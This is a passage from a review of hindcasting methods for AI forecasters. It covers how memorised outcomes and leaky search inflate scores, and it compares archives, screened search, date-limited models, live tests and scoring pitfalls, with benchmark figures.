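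Eliseev and Seleznev tested the same kind of instruction without needing to know the outcomes. They gave a model a set of economic statistics, told it to use no other knowledge from after a certain date, and asked for a forecast of US interest rates, inflation or growth a year ahead. Then they repeated the request, changing only the stated current date to one far in the future. A model that used only the permitted information should give similar forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did.

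Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, examined whether a tester could ask a model which outcomes it knows and drop those from the test. They assembled 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and had models pick the right value from three or four options. To avoid counting simple guesses as knowledge, they left out numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would get about 27 per cent of the remaining 1,340 right, and GPT-5 got 76 per cent.

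A separate question about each fact listed every value twice, once with a statement that the model knew it and once with a statement that it did not. GPT-5 chose "I know this value" for only 38 per cent of the facts, but it got 61 per cent of the others right when asked for the value alone. For Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, it chose the correct price, $55.51, with the statement that it did not know the value. When told that the date was 31 December 2020 and asked for a prediction, it again picked the correct price and said it did not know the outcome, and a hindcast would have counted that answer as an excellent forecast.

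Across all the facts, telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date cut its claims to know the outcome from 39 per cent to 1 per cent, but its accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 per cent. The instruction therefore changed how the model labelled its answers but hardly changed the answers. Picking the right price from four options is easier than producing it unprompted, so these accuracy figures probably overstate how much a model would recall when asked an open question.

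In this study, most stated cutoffs either matched the date when the model's accuracy fell or came after it. GPT-5's accuracy fell in late 2024, in line with its stated cutoff. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fell to chance in mid-2021, more than two years before its stated cutoff, but Pęzik and colleagues found that the same model knew about news up to September 2023. A cutoff measured on share prices may therefore be too early for a hindcast about elections.

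### How much memorised outcomes improve a score

A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check can indicate leakage where there is none. Five leading models were tested only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have learned the answers in training. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 on a Brier scale. This is probably because a model has fresher background knowledge about events soon after its cutoff, which it can legitimately use.

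To measure the effect of leakage, researchers trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on text that differed only in whether its news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes. With one document per question, the copy given the outcomes had a Brier score about 0.01 better than the other's. The gap grew to about 0.04 with 16 documents and 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, it ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

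A simple formula explains why even a vague memory of the outcome can matter. Suppose a model's honest forecast is H, the outcome is Y (1 or 0), and the leak moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

P = (1 − w)H + wY

If a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the actual outcome, the error shrinks to (1 − w) times its size without the leak. The Brier score squares the error, so it shrinks to (1 − w)² times its original value. For example, if the forecast without the leak is 0.4 and the event happens, the score is 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 0.7, cuts the score by three quarters, to 0.09.

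Zhang and Stadie then looked for sudden changes in leading models' scores at their stated cutoffs. They found one clear case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They compared its scores on past questions with those of forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after (95 per cent confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). The improvement per question may be smaller, because the same kind of estimate was about double the true effect in the experiment with planted outcomes. They found no significant leakage in five other models, but those tests could easily have missed effects below about 0.05, and in some cases below 0.1.

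### Whether published scores would fall

Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they had no proof that published scores would fall if testers fixed these problems, since a system may not have used the clues available to it. El Lahib and colleagues supply part of the missing evidence with an audit that found leaks for most questions and showed that a model scores much better when it reads them. But they did not rerun any published system without the leaks, so the audit does not show how much a particular score would change.

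In 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley announced that a simple system built on GPT-4o forecast better than people. FutureSearch, which declared a conflict of interest because it sells AI forecasting, reported that the result did not seem to hold on another set of questions and that the system's search had let in information from after the forecast dates. The new questions may also have been harder, so leakage may not explain the whole difference. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that most claims that AI matches the best human forecasters came from hindcasts, and that large live tests had not reliably reproduced them. In Metaculus's live comparisons, top human forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems in May 2026, though the systems were steadily improving.

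## Designs that keep the future out, and how to read their scores

Testers have four main ways to keep later information away from a language model that forecasts past events:

| Design | What it blocks | Main cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen archive of documents | Pages written or changed after the forecast date | Collecting the documents | Outcomes the model learned in training |
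| Screened live search | Most pages with later information | Extra checking, and the loss of some clean pages | Leaks the screen misses, and outcomes the model learned in training |
| Model trained only on text up to a date | Outcomes in the training data | Training a new model for each date | Misdated training text |
| Live test | The outcome itself | Waiting | Nothing from the future, but the model can copy other people's forecasts |

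### Frozen archives

FutureSearch collects its archive on the day it writes a question. It says its research agents store 10,000 to 20,000 web pages per question, and that the forecasting agent can later search only those pages. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and reported results comparable to those of live forecasts. The second edition, by Liptay and colleagues, stores about 15 million documents for its 1,417 questions from October 2025. Because stored pages cannot change, the agent cannot see text added to an old page later.

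The archive can't remove what a model learned in training, so each set of questions is useful for only a limited time. Claude Opus 4.7, whose knowledge cutoff is January 2026, seemed to use later knowledge when it answered the October 2025 questions. FutureSearch therefore has to keep writing questions and storing pages. The test is also getting more expensive to run. FutureSearch says the newest models cost more than $3 per forecast at full effort, or over $6,000 for one pass through the third edition.

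An archive can also lack the page that a forecaster needs. Liptay and colleagues ran an agent eight times on each of 200 hard questions, and for 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50 per cent. The researchers could not tell whether the archive lacked the key facts, the question was too hard, or something unlikely had happened.

How models get their evidence can change which one scores better. When each agent did its own research, Claude Opus 4.6 had a better Brier score than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.131 versus 0.143, where lower is better). When both worked from the same prepared summaries, Gemini did better, with 0.141 to Opus's 0.153.

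Tao, Li and Fan (2026) point out in *ForecastGym* that Bench to the Future still ranks its stored pages with live Google search, so present-day rankings may affect what an agent finds. They stored the search results instead. From 14 September 2026, they ran searches every two days on 150 open questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. After the outcomes were known, they repeated some of the searches for 60 questions with the date filters on.

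On Tavily, a search service for AI agents, the filtered results nearly stated the outcome for 60 per cent of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 with the results recorded live and 0.137 with the later, filtered ones (lower is better). The model, questions and search terms were the same, so most of the 0.087 improvement probably came from leaks. With filtered results from another service, Exa, the model scored 0.080. The drawback of recorded searches is that the search terms are fixed, so testing an agent that would search for something else requires collecting new results live.

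### HINDCAST, an archive of Reddit posts

Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, built their archive from 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, dated January 2024 to January 2026. They tested nine small and medium-sized open models on 216 Polymarket questions. Each model answered once from memory and once after searching the archive, which returned only documents written before the forecast date. The archive improved the Brier score of eight models. Four of the nine show the range of results:

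| Model | Brier score from memory | Brier score with archive | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.214 | 0.184 | 70.5% | 71.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.250 | 0.230 | 66.1% | 60.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 | 58.7% | 51.2% |

Accuracy here is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong more often with the archive, but its Brier score improved because it was less confident when it was wrong. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was the only model whose Brier score got worse. Ye and colleagues suspect that its long reasoning left too little room for the evidence.

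Searching helped most on sports, awards and commodity prices, where Reddit users discuss checkable facts in the weeks before the outcome. It hurt most on entertainment, where nearly all the questions asked whether a certain song would be number one on the Billboard chart, and the answer was nearly always no. The models usually predicted no from memory, but often switched to yes after reading fans' excitement about a new release.

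The way Ye and colleagues selected their questions probably exaggerates the benefit of searching. They started with 3,427 resolved markets and had a language model look in the archive for evidence on each one. The model gave 2 points for strong evidence of the actual outcome and 1 for weak evidence, and subtracted 1 for evidence against it. They kept only markets with strong evidence. This removes questions that Reddit users ignored, but probably also many on which they were wrong, so a forecaster who trusts Reddit will do better on the remaining questions than on questions chosen in advance. Qwen3-32B judged the evidence and also gained the most from searching, so the selection may have favoured questions whose evidence that model finds convincing.

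The archive's end date, 31 January 2026, is another limit. Ye and colleagues set each forecast date to the day before the market closed, but no later than the end of the archive. Most markets closed after the archive ended, and the median gap between the forecast date and the close was 23 days. They argue that adding new markets can keep the test ahead of new models, but without newer Reddit posts, the evidence for each new market will be older.

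### Screening live search results

A tester without an archive can search the live web and remove the leaks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) uses four layers of protection. The search engine leaves out pages dated after the forecast date. A language model then reads the remaining results and removes any that contain later information. Tools that fetch statistics return only data up to the forecast date. The system also blocks pages likely to show the answer, such as the market's own page.

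To check the screening, Murphy had a second language model reread 2,272 search results. It found 341 leaks, of which the screen had caught 320. About 1.5 per cent of the results that reached the forecasting agent still contained a leak, but these leaks affected 14 of the 76 questions for which the agent had searched the web, or about 18 per cent. No person checked the second model's verdicts.

The screen also removed 577 of the clean results (30 per cent), so the agent had less to read than it would in a live test. But screening can make forecasting too easy. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an article that pointed to the wrong outcome until someone updated it. A live forecaster would have read the misleading version, while a screen removes the article.

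Some testers combine a screen with an archive. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) did this for 287 questions in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, and searching improved the Brier scores of all eight models they tested. Their software writes questions for any past date, so the test is easy to renew, but the wording may give away the outcome, as it has in other questions written after the event.

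*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes TimeSPEC, a system that checks the model's reasoning as well as its sources. The model searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons. The system splits the reasons into single claims and looks up when each became public. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes new reasons, which the system also checks. The final forecast uses only the question and the claims that passed.

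Zhang and colleagues also measure how much of a forecast rests on leaked claims:

leaked share = Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|

Here ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i became public after the forecast date and 0 otherwise. The weight φᵢ is the claim's Shapley value, its average effect on the prediction over all possible orders of adding the claims. A leaked claim that hardly affects the forecast therefore gets little weight.

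On 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs, Qwen3.5-35B with an ordinary date filter had a leaked share of 13.1 per cent and a Brier score of 0.146. With TimeSPEC, the leaked share fell to 1.8 per cent and the Brier score worsened to 0.161. The effect was larger when the model had to rank stocks as of 1 December 2019 by their returns over the next six months, which included the Covid crash. On a scale where random ranking scores 0.5, its score fell from 0.724 to 0.613. For US Supreme Court cases, where earlier rulings are a good guide, performance barely changed.

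TimeSPEC can check only the claims that a model writes down. The model may still use an outcome it learned in training to choose a probability while citing only old facts. In the experiments by Li and colleagues described earlier, models rarely mentioned later events in their written reasoning, even when they did better on questions whose outcomes they could have learned in training. A low leaked share is therefore good evidence of clean sources but weak evidence that the model has not used its memory.

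### Models trained only on older text

A model trained only on text from before a given date cannot have memorized later events. DatedGPT is a family of models trained on text divided by year, and Talkie is a 13-billion-parameter model whose training text stops at 1930. In principle, such models allow hindcasts over decades. FutureSearch mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Owain Evans to train a model on text up to 2019 and see whether it could predict Covid-19.

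The main problem is that these models are weak forecasters. Murphy considers Talkie too small and too poor at reasoning and using tools to forecast reliably. A tester also needs a new model for every forecast date and can't apply the method to a commercial model. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the leading models forecast.

### ForecastBench and other live tests

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, issues new questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Others come from data series and ask, for example, whether a share price will rise. Its leaderboard uses an index, 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the average Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Always answering 50 per cent gives 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100. Murphy gives the top of the leaderboard on 20 April 2026:

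| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Median of superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) | 70.9 |
| Cassi | 67.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, given the crowd's forecast, no search | 67.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5, given the crowd's forecast, no search | 67.2 |
| Foresight-32B | 67.2 |

An index of 70.9 corresponds to an adjusted Brier score of about 0.085, and 67.9 to about 0.103. In summer 2026, FutureSearch reported that its agent had overtaken the median superforecaster.

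### Testing rules for combining forecasts

Forecasting sites store each person's forecasts with the time they made them. A tester can pick any past date, combine the forecasts that existed then in a new way, and score the result. The forecasts can't reflect memory of the outcome, because people made them before it happened. But if the new method gives more weight to people with good records, those records must include only questions that had resolved by the forecast date.

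Suppose three people gave an event probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95. The median is 0.7 and the mean is 0.75. A third rule averages the logarithms of the odds, which gives confident forecasts more influence, and produces 0.80. The third rule scores best if the event happens and the median scores best if it doesn't, so finding out which rule is better requires a large set of questions.

Liptay and colleagues ran such a test with AI agents in place of people. On 1,367 questions, the mean of four agents' forecasts scored 0.125, beating the best single agent's 0.130. Murphy proves that the mean forecast can never have a worse Brier score than the average of the individual scores, but it can be worse than the best individual score. When Tao and colleagues averaged four models, the result was no better than the best one.

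People also practise on past questions, using sites such as the pastcasting tool described earlier. They can get feedback on dozens of forecasts in an afternoon instead of waiting months. Liptay and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which training in forecasting principles improved people's accuracy by 6 to 12 per cent, but that is evidence for teaching the principles, not for practising on old questions.

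### Copying the crowd

A model that finds the market price can match the market without any forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues warn that this makes comparisons between models and human crowds circular. On the ForecastBench leaderboard, two of the top five AI entries were ordinary models that received the crowd's forecast and did no research.

One remedy is to give every system the crowd's forecast and measure how much the system improves on it. Murphy built a baseline that uses no language model. It repeats the market price where there is one and otherwise uses the historical rate for that type of question. The baseline scored 69.9 on 400 ForecastBench questions, and neither Cassi nor Grok did significantly better overall. Murphy's own system scored 73.3. Its improvement over the baseline was statistically significant overall and on the questions from data series, but not on the market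 questions alone.

Tao and colleagues did the opposite and hid any search result that showed the price. In their main comparison, the best of four models scored 0.217 just before the events, while the market scored 0.176. Without search results, none of the models did better than always answering 50 per cent.

### Many questions that depend on one event

Suppose 100 questions about 2025 all depend on who wins the 2024 US election, and each candidate has an even chance. An honest forecaster answers 50 per cent to every question and scores 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and answers every question accordingly scores either 0 or 1. The gambler's average of 0.5 is much worse, but half the time the gambler beats every honest forecaster. If eight gamblers each pick at random, at least one will almost certainly get a perfect score and top the leaderboard.

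Real questions are rarely this closely linked, and Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models gamble in this way. But a model that happens to be overconfident in the right direction will rank at the top even if it isn't gambling. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing over several separate periods. Both the forecast date and the period in which the questions resolve have to change, so that the election is still unknown in only one of the tests. Tao and colleagues also limit each real-world event to one question.

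### The mix of questions

A Brier score depends heavily on how predictable the questions are. If events of a certain kind happen with probability b, a forecaster who always says b will score b(1 − b) on average. Ye and colleagues started with a pool of markets in which 17 per cent resolved yes, so always forecasting 17 per cent would score about 0.14. They then selected a nearly even mix of yes and no, for which the best constant answer scores 0.25. Qwen3-32B's 0.179 is good on the even mix, but would be worse than a constant answer on the original pool.

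The mix of questions also affects which skills count. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events that happen 5 per cent of the time. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the even-odds questions scores 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions gets a better score, about 0.10.

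The mix of topics in a test also affects the scores. In the study by Tao and colleagues, standard sports bets made up more than half of the test, and models came within 0.004 of the market on them. Nearly all of the models' disadvantage came from other subjects. A test with more sports questions would have made the models look almost as good as the market.

The remedy is to compare forecasters on the same questions and report the results by topic. Murphy found that differences in question difficulty explained 62 per cent of the variation in scores. Taking the difference between two systems' scores on each question removes most of that noise. FutureSearch did this on 1,810 questions and found that its system led the best single-model agent in its comparison by 0.010, with a margin of error of about 0.003. It warns that with only a few dozen questions, almost any two competent systems will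 be tied. That warning applies to the result of Wang and colleagues, whose best agents matched Polymarket on 54 questions.

### The same system tested both ways

FutureSearch's forecasting system scored 0.1217 on the third edition of Bench to the Future, a hindcasting benchmark, the best result in the company's comparison. In the summer of 2026, nearly the same system placed first among 163 bots in a live Metaculus tournament. The good hindcast result was therefore not due only to leakage or overfitting. But the benchmark and the tournament used different questions and scoring, so the results don't show the size of any gap between hindcast and live performance. FutureSearch also reported the hindcast score itself, and Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page, which republishes results from the benchmark, omits the system because it combines several agent runs.

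Murphy compares a hindcast with live forecasts. Cassi, Grok and Foresight submitted their forecasts to ForecastBench live, while Murphy's system answered the same questions later. Its lead of 2.4 points over Cassi may therefore come partly from leaks that the screen missed, or from a newer model. Murphy acknowledges that the hindcast does not establish how well the system would do live.
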